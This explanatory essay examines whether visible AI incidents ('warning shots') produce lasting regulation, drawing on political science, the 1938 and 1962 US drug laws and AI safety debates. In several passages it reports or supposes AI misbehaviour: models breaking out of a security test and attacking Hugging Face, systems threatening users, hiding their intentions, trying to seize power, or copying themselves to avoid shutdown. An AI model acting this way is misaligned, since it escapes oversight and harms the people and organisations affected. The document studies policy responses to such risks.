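# Predicted and actual public reactions to technology accidents and shocks

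## The assumption, and how it can be tested

In discussions of AI safety, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people that a larger danger is real. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* credits a 2019 article by the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the first use of the term in the field. The phrase has since spread well beyond specialists. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people called the episode a warning shot, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

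People who use the phrase usually expect a visible accident to alarm the public, the public to press governments to act, and governments to adopt lasting rules. According to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, the chief executive of an AI company privately told Russell, a computer scientist, that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", comparable to the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine, because governments would then regulate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build advanced AI, describes a "Chernobyl moment" as a common prediction about that race, although such a moment changes little in the paper's own model.

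Writers differ on how far they accept the assumption. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as a fact of human nature: "Without a warning shot, humans tend not to act." *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests only that measures now politically out of reach, such as pauses or mandatory oversight, may become open to discussion after a concrete incident. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls the assumption a fantasy, the AI safety version of the saying that "regulation is written in blood".

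Campaigners' best strategy depends on who is right. Those who expect an accident to win people over to their side can wait for one. If accidents change little, they have to win their rules through ordinary politics. If the outcome depends on what people set up beforehand, they should be drafting bills now.

### The chain and its arithmetic

The assumption holds only if seven things happen. An AI incident must occur, and people must see it. They must blame AI for it, and not just a careless operator or a foreign enemy. They must then demand action, and a government must pass a rule. The rule must last, and it must address the danger that the incident revealed.

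*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours halting work on more capable systems, similarly divides the question into eight conditions. The event has to be likely, early enough for people to respond, visceral, and sudden and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI, and it has to turn them against further AI development. A worked-out response also has to be available, with well-placed advocates. The condition about turning against AI development matters because people who "demand action" may want more AI. The essay argues that after a pandemic that someone started with AI's help, governments might well want more AI for preparedness and monitoring, and that after an AI-assisted cyberattack they might want AI-run defences. The essay's standard is demanding because it counts a response as a success only if it restrains AI development itself. Many events that fail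 this standard could meet a looser one that required only compulsory incident reports.

Even favourable odds at each link produce a poor total. Suppose that every link holds with a probability of 70 per cent, given that all the earlier ones have held. The probability of the complete chain is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08,

or about one in twelve. At 90 per cent per link the total is 48 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is below 1 per cent. The figures are illustrations, not estimates.

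Calculations of this sort can go badly wrong. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each at most a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at an overall chance of 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* attributes such errors to the probabilities people multiply. They judge a late stage by how it looks today, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already happened. They tend to choose middling probabilities. They also forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, which was Silver's last stage.

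The links of the warning-shot chain are unlikely to be independent, because nearly all of them depend partly on how spectacular the incident is. Suppose that half of all incidents are spectacular and have a 95 per cent chance of passing each of the six links after the incident itself, while the other half are obscure and have a 45 per cent chance at each link. Someone who averages the two will give every link a probability of 70 per cent and conclude that 12 per cent of incidents pass all six. The true share is 37 per cent, almost all of it from the spectacular half. If the chance of an incident is also 70 per cent, the probability of the whole chain is 26 per cent rather than 8 per cent.

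Dependence between the steps can also lower the total. A disaster shocking enough to force a quick vote may, for that reason, produce a rule that misses the danger. Some rules become law without any public outcry because officials or companies want them, so a low figure for this chain does not imply a low figure for AI regulation in general.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists worked on the same problem long before AI. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that calls attention to a problem, and Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, made the idea precise enough to measure. Under Birkland's definition, quoted in full in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden, relatively rare, and can reasonably be defined as harmful or as revealing the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or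 could fall, on a definable area or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get.

Harm that builds up over months does not fit the definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues doubt that even COVID-19 meets it, since the pandemic was not sudden and did not surprise experts. Officials tend to learn of slow harms through what Kingdon called indicators, meaning statistics and other measures of a problem. By that reasoning, a steady rise in AI-assisted fraud would be an indicator, while a single night on which AI agents emptied thousands of bank accounts would be a potential focusing event.

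The word "potential" is also useful for warning shots. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, an online discussion, one participant looks for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who doubt that AI threatens human survival. Another replies that this bar is too high, and that COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning shot for pandemics. A more serious problem is that defining warning shots as events that change minds makes "warning shots change minds" true whatever happens, so no historical evidence can test it. Definitions also differ in how much harm they require. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes one that requires a global catastrophe, while AISafety.info records a broad usage in which an AI system's failed attempt to escape its safeguards is enough.

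An accident can make AI one of the problems competing for policymakers' attention, but a new rule also needs a bill and a majority to pass it. In Kingdon's theory, three streams run through government more or less independently. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains the proposals that people offer as solutions. The politics stream contains the balance of parties, the preferences of interest groups, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which a rule can pass. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this picture to an older "garbage can" theory of organisations, in which people look for problems that their existing solutions might answer.

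### The attention cycle

Windows close partly because the public loses interest. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described how this happens as an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays it little attention. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when the public takes an interest.
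2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events. People become frightened and at the same time confident that society can solve the problem quickly, without reordering itself.
3. People realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a great deal of money and also sacrifices from large groups who benefit from things as they are. Downs's example is smog, which comes in large part from cars that millions of people want to go on driving.
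4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others become bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sinks into a "twilight realm" of lesser attention with occasional revivals. Institutions and programmes that date from the period of enthusiasm almost always persist.

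According to Downs, the cycle applies only to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, intrinsically exciting. Harm from AI products that most of their users find helpful would fit this description fairly well.

In the final stage of the cycle, an agency can outlive the alarm that created it, so the cycle is not simply a theory of forgetting. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that Downs leaves it unclear whether the public discovers the costs before or after the government has acted. The order matters a great deal, because an agency that already exists does not dissolve itself when interest drops. They coded 2,071 changes in US federal organisation between 1933 and 1982, including new bodies, replacements and abolitions. In five policy areas, among them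 defence, welfare and transportation, this activity was on average 66 per cent greater after the peak decade than before it. Because the count includes reorganisations and closures, it is much weaker evidence that government kept protecting people than that it remained active on a subject.

### Scoring a response

Polls can mislead when they measure concern, which is how worried people say they are about an issue, but not salience, which is how high they rank it against other issues. Resources' *Public opinion on the environment* shows that the two can differ widely. By the mid-1990s concern for the environment was close to universal among Americans. Yet when Roper Starch asked in January 1996 which problems troubled people most, 12 per cent named air and water pollution and 47 per cent named crime and lawlessness. Legislators can safely neglect an issue that doesn't affect how people vote,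 even if everyone worries about it. A jump in worry after an AI incident is therefore weak evidence of political pressure unless AI also rises in the ranking.

Comparing a reactor accident with a data breach or a chatbot scandal requires scoring them all on the same stages of response.

| Stage | Evidence | When an observer can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | News stories, online searches, speeches in the legislature | Within days or weeks |
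| Opinion | Polls from before and after the event, on concern and on salience | Within weeks or months |
| Proposed rule | A bill, draft regulation or formal agency proposal | Usually within months |
| Adopted rule | A binding law or regulation | Often only after a year or more |
| Enforcement | Inspections, fines, staff and budgets | After the rule takes effect |
| Survival | The rule, agency or programme still operates | Five years after the event |

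A lasting policy response is a binding rule, agency or funded programme that still operates five years after the event. Rollback means that a government repeals, weakens or defunds a rule adopted after an event. The five-year cutoff is arbitrary, though in the United States it guarantees that at least one presidential election has taken place since the event. It also means that recent AI incidents cannot be fully scored yet. An event in July 2026 may already have drawn attention, shifted opinion and led to some proposed rules, but nobody can judge before July 2031 whether the policy response has lasted.

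A rule can survive without addressing the danger that prompted it. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, examines what followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the federal disaster agency, FEMA, into it. Yet the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well, and the failures that let the attacks happen were in other areas, such as intelligence work and immigration controls. The department easily passed the five-year mark. Birkland judges that the new emphasis on terrorism left the country considerably less able to deal with natural disasters, although FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks. DeLeo and colleagues argue more generally that a new law doesn't prove that policymakers learned anything, since many laws of this kind only send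 more money to existing programmes.

### Two traps

Textbooks are more likely to cover a disaster if it led to a famous law, so anyone who argues from remembered cases will find that disasters nearly always bring new laws. AI Impacts' collection has twelve entries from fields such as nuclear power and medical research, and ten of them list some change in rules or practice. But AI Impacts set out to collect events that shaped policy, so this proportion doesn't show how often accidents do so. Estimating that requires a base rate, the frequency of policy change across all events of a kind, including those that led to none. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings, for example, draw attention and reach the political agenda but do not often lead to policy change.

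People can also easily credit an event with a law that was already under way. AISafety.info presents the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a turning point in how Americans perceived nuclear risk. Perception may well have changed then, but regulation was already tightening. AI Impacts notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975 and that the industry had already cancelled many planned plants, so the accident reinforced an existing trend. Measuring the accident's effect would require knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe and the earlier trend only suggests.

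Even when a bill was drafted before an event, the event may have caused it to pass. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska in 1989, and Birkland concludes that public outrage over the spill ended the deadlock. To judge an event's effect, one needs to establish whether the bill was advancing or stalled beforehand. The event was probably necessary if the bill had failed for fourteen years, but probably not if it was gaining votes every session. Even then, several disasters may have contributed to a change that is credited to one. Research cited by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which open instead as experience of the same problem accumulates.

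## The case that a visible incident brings lasting rules

Scholars of regulation often tell the history of safety law as a series of disasters and the statutes that followed them. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 US drug law, describes this account as common and as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

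Disasters can bring lasting rules, even if they don't make people wise, as long as governments seldom change policy without a shock, visible victims make it hard for them to do nothing, and a rule is hard to remove once it has passed.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy changes in bursts. They called their theory punctuated equilibrium, a term from the study of fossils for species barely changing over long periods and then evolving in short bursts. A legislature can attend to only a few issues at once. It leaves the rest to committees, agencies and trade groups that specialise in a subject and mostly like things as they are, so policy moves in small steps or not at all. When an issue reaches the wider public and the national leadership, outsiders with other ideas get involved, the specialists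 lose control, and policy can change greatly in a short time. A disaster can start this process but does not always do so. In an endorsement of Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Baumgartner writes that governments "often do not learn anything even from terrible failures".

Victims matter because the people a safety rule would protect are usually unorganised, while its opponents are organised. A firm can work out what a testing requirement will cost it, but the people the requirement would save don't know who they are, and most will never hear of the bill. After a disaster, the victims have names and photographs, and a legislator who blocks the bill has to answer to their grieving parents.

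Once a rule passes, the inertia that delayed it helps keep it in place. Repeal needs the same majorities as passage did, and firms that have paid to comply may not want cheaper competitors. Anyone who weakens the rule also risks being blamed for the next disaster. If this is right, the attention cycle is a weak objection, because public interest only has to last until the vote.

### Elixir sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

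American drug law went through this sequence twice in 25 years. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed the federal government to take action against adulterated or mislabelled medicines, but did not require companies to test drugs before selling them. By 1933 Congress had amended the act in only five respects, according to Cavers in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers, a law professor, helped to draft the replacement that Senator Royal Copeland introduced on 12 June 1933.

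Drug makers fought the bill, as did publishers who depended on drug advertising and apple growers who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate. The Senate passed a version in 1935 and the House passed one in 1936. The bill died because the chambers could not agree on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House had still not acted by the autumn.

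That September the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of a drug that doctors already used successfully against streptococcal infections. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory had checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. On 11 October the American Medical Association received reports of deaths from doctors in Tulsa. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists then searched for the remaining bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Selling an untested poison was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none.

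Sources differ on how many people died. Cavers gives at least 73 and perhaps more than 90, while The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives 71 adults and 34 children. Junod's 2018 speech about the law that followed, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, gives 107 and cites an estimate that the full 240 gallons could have killed more than 4,000.

Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs that autumn, and the Senate passed it without debate on 5 May 1938. A similar House bill became part of the main bill, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 25 June. The maker of a new drug now had to send the government evidence that the drug was safe, and could sell it only if officials did not refuse the application within a set period, normally 60 days.

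Accounts differ on how much the deaths contributed to this law. Junod credits the "emotional horror" of the deaths with pushing the bill through Congress, and FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, likewise describes a public outcry propelling it. In Cavers's account, there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and the deaths were directly responsible only for the section on new drugs. The legislative record partly supports this reading. The bill had died in 1936 in a dispute over advertising, which Congress settled in March 1938, before the House voted, with a separate law that left advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. The campaign for that solution had begun before anyone took the elixir, and the settlement was unconnected with the poisonings. However, Cavers had helped to write the bill and may have been inclined to stress the drafting. The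 deaths may well have brought the vote forward by a year or more.

The general public probably did not force the vote either. Cavers complains that the bill never attracted wide attention. In five years the *New York Times* ran only one front-page story on it, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. People can be horrified by a poisoning without knowing that a bill exists. The pressure on Congress seems to have come largely from women's organisations and the FDA's own staff. Junod repeats a story, warning that it may not be true, that one of the last senators holding out was unsettled by rumours of a film about the elixir, with the child star Shirley Temple as a victim.

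The section written in response to the elixir deaths passed the Senate without debate, but the horror over them did little to protect unrelated parts of the bill from ordinary lobbying. In June 1938, eight months after the deaths, the apple growers persuaded the House to let any federal district court block the new regulations. The secretary of agriculture thought it would be better to keep the old law than to accept this, and only a late compromise between the House and Senate softened the clause.

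### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, went on sale in Germany in 1956 and later in more than 40 countries. It caused between 8,000 and 10,000 cases of birth defects and an unknown number of stillbirths, according to FDA historian John Swann in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The United States had about 17 cases. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received the application to sell the drug in September 1960, thought the evidence was poor, and kept asking for more. The FDA notes that she relied on the new-drug section of the 1938 law. Congress wrote that section after an earlier, smaller disaster, and 22 years later it helped keep most of the harm from thalidomide out of the country, which is strong evidence that a visible incident can bring lasting rules.

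Here too, a bill had been introduced before the incident. Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on drug prices in 1959, and a former company executive said there that some of the products did not work. Kefauver introduced his bill in 1961. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

Late in 1961 a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently traced the birth defects to thalidomide. In the spring of 1962 Helen Taussig, an American cardiologist who had seen the affected children in Europe, told Congress about them. A few newspaper reports appeared, then coverage stopped. It resumed in July, when Kefauver and his staff leaked the account of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which ran it on the front page. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that the drug might be in their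 medicine cabinets, since more than 1,000 doctors had received it for a supposed clinical investigation. Kefauver reintroduced the bill with provisions the FDA had drafted, both chambers passed it unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it eight days later.

Thalidomide's role in 1962 is easier to see than the elixir's in 1938, because a contested bill gained unanimous support within three months. The bill did lose the price controls that Senator Kefauver had originally wanted, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The facts about thalidomide had been public for more than half a year, but they changed nothing until Kefauver, whose bill had stalled, gave them to a newspaper. This suggests that the accident was not enough by itself. A large legislature may nearly always contain somebody with a stalled bill, but the outcome then depends on that person's skill as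 well as on the accident.

Almost all of the victims lived abroad, and about seven of the 17 American cases came from drugs that parents had brought home from other countries. Congress acted after what was largely a near miss for the United States, which should encourage people who hope that a mild incident will be enough to prompt new rules.

Whether the law fit the danger is more debatable. Its most important new requirement was proof that a drug works, and thalidomide did work as a sedative. Other provisions were more relevant, since they required informed consent from patients in drug trials and gave the FDA more control over the trials. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, a hostile account from the libertarian Cato Institute (2024), contends that the law would have done little to prevent the birth defects and has caused deaths for six decades by reducing the number of useful new drugs. It adds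 that the FDA learned about the birth defects only when the public did. That is fair, but by then Kelsey had kept the drug off the market for over a year on other grounds. This also supports the critics, because it means the 1938 law was enough to stop thalidomide.

These critics are still arguing against a requirement that Congress passed in 1962, which is good evidence that such rules are hard to remove, whatever their net effect on lives. Ryan points out in *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* that an amended version of the 1938 Act also remains in effect. Both laws met the five-year test for a lasting policy response long ago.

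The two cases still can't show how often accidents produce laws. When the elixir deaths became known, the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, listed other medicines that were then killing or blinding people, among them dinitrophenol and cinchophen. None of them had led to a new law. They had harmed people one at a time over several years, whereas the elixir killed its victims within weeks and under a single brand name. Drug law also changes without shocks. *History of Federal Regulation* lists 19 major US laws on drugs, devices and related products between 1902 and 1992. They include the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encourages research on rare diseases, and a 1992 act on the fees that companies pay for drug reviews, neither of which was prompted by a mass poisoning.

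### Sleepwalk bias

If governments respond to visible danger more often than people expect, forecasts of disaster will tend to be too gloomy. Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that they are, because forecasters too often assume that people will sleepwalk into a catastrophe and underrate how hard people will work to avoid one. Schubert's examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that programmers repaired before the year 2000.

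Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, so somebody who reads it as a prediction will expect too much harm. Speakers have a motive to blur the two, because when everyone knows that some action will follow, "disaster is likely" moves an audience more than "disaster is likely unless we act".

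The argument is weaker than its examples make it look. Disasters that people averted are easy to find, but so are disasters that happened despite warnings, and Schubert offers no representative sample of either. Schubert claims only that the bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, which other reasons could outweigh, and accepts that optimistic forecasts may turn out wrong because they make people relax. Y2K is also an odd precedent for warning shots, since programmers fixed the fault before any major failure. If people respond that well to a danger they only foresee, campaigners may not need an accident.

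### Who expects AI incidents to work

The best-known exchange on the subject, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, began on 26 March 2020 with a question from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. Kokotajlo doubted that convincing incidents were likely. To frighten people by trying to seize power, Kokotajlo argued, an AI system would have to be capable enough to do real damage but weak enough to fail, and a system in that narrow range would probably realise this and wait. Kokotajlo estimated about a 5 per cent chance that a system would take the risk anyway, get part of the way and fail.

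The most optimistic reply was that there would be plenty of smaller failures that look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users, and AI soldiers deserting. These would convince most people that there is a serious problem. Kokotajlo conceded that a series of minor incidents could persuade sceptics just as well as a large one, and was much more likely. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives another reason to expect smaller failures. Early arguments about AI safety often assumed that AI would go quickly from seeming safe to causing a catastrophe, but that assumption looks weaker now that AI systems have turned out to be very good at some tasks and poor at others.

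The optimist in the 2020 exchange also thought the warnings could fail, because developers might remove each kind of visible misbehaviour until the only dangerous systems left were those that could hide their intentions for long enough. Whether the earlier incidents had served as warnings would then depend on how far people generalised from them. Congress generalised well in 1938, when it required evidence of safety for every new drug instead of only banning diethylene glycol in medicines. That law later allowed Kelsey to block thalidomide, an unrelated drug.

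In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) expects voters' opinions on AI to move quickly once the danger stops being theoretical. The article discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain draws a comparison with the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. There is a hint of the same pattern in the AI poll, where voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but favoured one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

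The abortion comparison suggests that an AI accident could make AI a more salient issue, but it supports little beyond that. The ruling changed how people voted, but the federal right did not come back. The ruling was also a deliberate act by identifiable judges, on a subject most Americans had held views about for decades. After an AI accident, people might first have to work out whom to blame.

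### Rivalry between states

One weakness of the drug cases as a guide to AI is that governments also regard AI as a source of military strength. Congress could regulate medicines without worrying that another country would gain power over the United States by selling untested ones. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a startling display of AI in war would probably lead to more investment, and that if a rival matched American abilities, the United States would want the lead even more. If the incident were a foreign attack on power or water supplies, people would be angry at the foreign state, not the technology.

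Defenders can reply that the drug laws mostly controlled what companies could sell to Americans, and a country can control the sale of AI services in the same way, wherever their makers are based. Thalidomide was invented in Germany, but it still had to pass Kelsey's review before it could be sold in the United States. Other countries may also copy such rules. Swann, the FDA's historian, says the 1962 law changed drug regulation globally. Even without foreign rivals, drug laws were politically difficult. Cavers thought the opposition to the 1930s drug bill was potentially more formidable than the opposition to most New Deal laws, since nearly every member of the House had businesses in their district that the bill would affect.

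This reply is convincing for tests before release, compulsory incident reports and liability for harm, but much less so for limits on how powerful a country's own laboratories may make their systems, especially systems they never sell. If the Cato Institute is right that the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs, Americans went without some medicines, but no rival state grew stronger as a result. A law that slowed American AI development could give a rival time to catch up, so legislators would have a reason to resist it that Congress did not have in 1938 or 1962.

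## The case that incidents change little

People who doubt that an AI accident would bring useful rules make four separate claims: governments will not act, people will not agree on what the incident showed, no clear incident will come until it is too late to respond, or governments will act on the wrong thing. Writers often shift from one claim to another, although evidence against one may not weaken the others. Someone can be sure that Congress would ignore an AI accident, for example, without having a view on how likely an accident is.

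### Soares's inference from the pandemic

The best-known argument that governments will not act comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, reasons from COVID-19 to AI in roughly five steps:

1. The pandemic was a warning shot about biological risk. It cost trillions of dollars and, by Soares's count, tens of millions of lives.
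2. One fitting response was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Few people would have lost much by it, because the laboratories often run on public money and only a handful of researchers were keen on the work.
3. Campaigners tried to get governments to act sensibly, and achieved "approximately nothing".
4. AI is a much harder case. Enormous economic interests favour rushing ahead, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
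5. Governments that fail at the easier task, even after a disaster, will fail at the harder one.

The last step resembles what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the same institute, calls the law of continued failure. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored as plain text. A country incompetent enough to do this, he argues, would also be too incompetent to correct course after a hundred million passwords leaked.

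American drug law does not fit this rule well. Congress let companies sell untested medicines for three decades, then passed a requirement good enough to keep thalidomide off the market. Yudkowsky makes an exception for systems that already do most things right and fail at only a step or two. The United States in 1937 may qualify, since it had a drafted bill and an agency able to track down nearly all of the elixir. It is much less clear that any government is that close to regulating advanced AI well.

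Soares's third step may be overstated. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* says, from an admittedly vague recollection, that leading biosecurity experts were not focused on a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress. If few people pushed for a ban, its absence is poor evidence of how governments respond to pressure. A commenter on Soares's essay replied that if campaigners neglected such an easy case, that is a bad sign for AI too. American policy has also shifted since 2022. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding gain-of-function research, though they saw little or no global coordination.

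COVID-19 also lacked an agreed culprit. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay published four months before Soares's, argues that Three Mile Island is the better comparison because the public had an industry to blame. It predicts that AI research would nearly shut down if an AI laboratory were responsible for millions of deaths. Nuclear regulation was already tightening before Three Mile Island, so the accident is a weaker precedent than the essay suggests, but the point about blame is sound. Rob Bensinger, replying to a similar objection under Soares's essay, pointed out that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which protects against both natural and engineered viruses, so doubt about the virus's origin cannot excuse that neglect.

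The inference from one failure to another is the weakest part of the argument. One failure should lower confidence in governments, but not to zero. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had doubted in 2020 that convincing incidents were likely, replied that COVID-19 is a single example and that a government can be bad at one task and good at a harder one. Kokotajlo suggested perhaps a 10 per cent chance of sane government behaviour on AI. Other readers named the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases as cases where governments had done better. One of them recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Many people want AI, so the slow spread of nuclear weapons is a better counterexample. Governments did want those weapons, but both superpowers had reasons to keep them from smaller states and the leverage to do so.

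Soares has some sympathy for a different hope, that sensible advisers will be more senior by the time AI arrives. But Soares writes that anyone who relies on this hope has to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

### Change without a law, and how much change counts

Several readers replied that they had never expected warning shots to produce laws. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, hoped instead that an incident would convince AI companies that the danger was real. Two other readers put numbers on the effect. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot unlikely, at under 10 per cent. If one happened, Larsen gave an 80 per cent chance that it would shift resources and caution towards safety, and a 70 per cent chance that this shift would be enough. The chance of success after an incident is then 56 per cent. Eli Lifland,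 a forecaster, gave 75 per cent for an incident, 50 per cent for campaigners having a good plan, 35 per cent for their having the influence to get it carried out, and 5 per cent for the plan averting a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened:

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent.

Even assuming an incident has happened, Lifland's figure is below 1 per cent. The two answered slightly different questions, because Lifland counted only futures that go well because of the incident. But much of the gap probably comes from how hard each thinks it is to make advanced AI safe, which studies of public reactions cannot settle. Lifland called 0.66 per cent "pretty high" for a single influence on AI risk. If human survival is at stake, a response that almost always fails may still be worth preparing for.

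*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* applies a much stricter test, counting an incident as convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. The elixir deaths would fail an equivalent test, since Congress never wanted to stop the development of medicines. The essay cites a forecasting study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which sceptics about AI risk put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise it to 1 per cent if evaluators found an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25 per cent after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

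The essay takes these answers as a sign of inertia. But the sceptics may have given low numbers because they expected a disaster on that scale to serve as a warning shot, provoking a strong public reaction that would reduce the danger. The essay rejects this explanation because even a ten-year pause would end. That is a reason to doubt that the sceptics' optimism was justified, but they may still have been optimistic when they answered.

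The attack on Hugging Face offers some early support for Hubinger and Shah. According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), a letter published afterwards partly united the leading AI companies and supporters of a pause. Legislators seem to have been less interested. *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), a newsletter, reports that when reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the attack had come up in meetings on Capitol Hill, he answered "not really". The White House had meanwhile sent three developers a draft framework for testing their models. Voluntary commitments can start within weeks, but a company can also drop them without permission, and it has a reason to do so if a competitor never made them.

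### Disagreement about what happened

Soares assumes that COVID-19 was a warning, but Gwern Branwen (2024), in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People observe only that a system misbehaved. One person may infer a larger danger, while another sees a minor bug for the developer to patch. Similarly, people can treat the times commanders almost launched nuclear weapons during the Cold War as evidence of great danger, or as evidence that the safeguards worked, since no city was destroyed.

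Branwen expects the early misbehaviour of AI systems to look amateurish, even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill somebody. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened its users, and the threats became a running joke. Engineers call the longer-term result normalisation of deviance, in which each fault that does no immediate harm makes the next one seem more acceptable. Investigators find the many ignored faults only after a serious accident, such as an explosion at a steel plant.

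Branwen's argument depends partly on defining "warning shot" narrowly, as an event in which nothing bad happened, and calling anything worse a disaster. In the broader usage, the elixir poisonings were a warning shot, and nobody dismissed them as a minor bug. The argument is most convincing for failed attempts and laboratory findings.

Even there, the Hugging Face attack partly contradicted the prediction. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) observes that little about the attack was new, yet it made more of an impression than earlier incidents. OpenAI, which had good reason to present it as a bug, called it a "warning shot" to the world, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI*. People agreed on the label but still disagreed about the danger. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. By October, Higgins (2026)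 was arguing in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had simply not restricted its agents properly, and that commentators had panicked because they accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products are.

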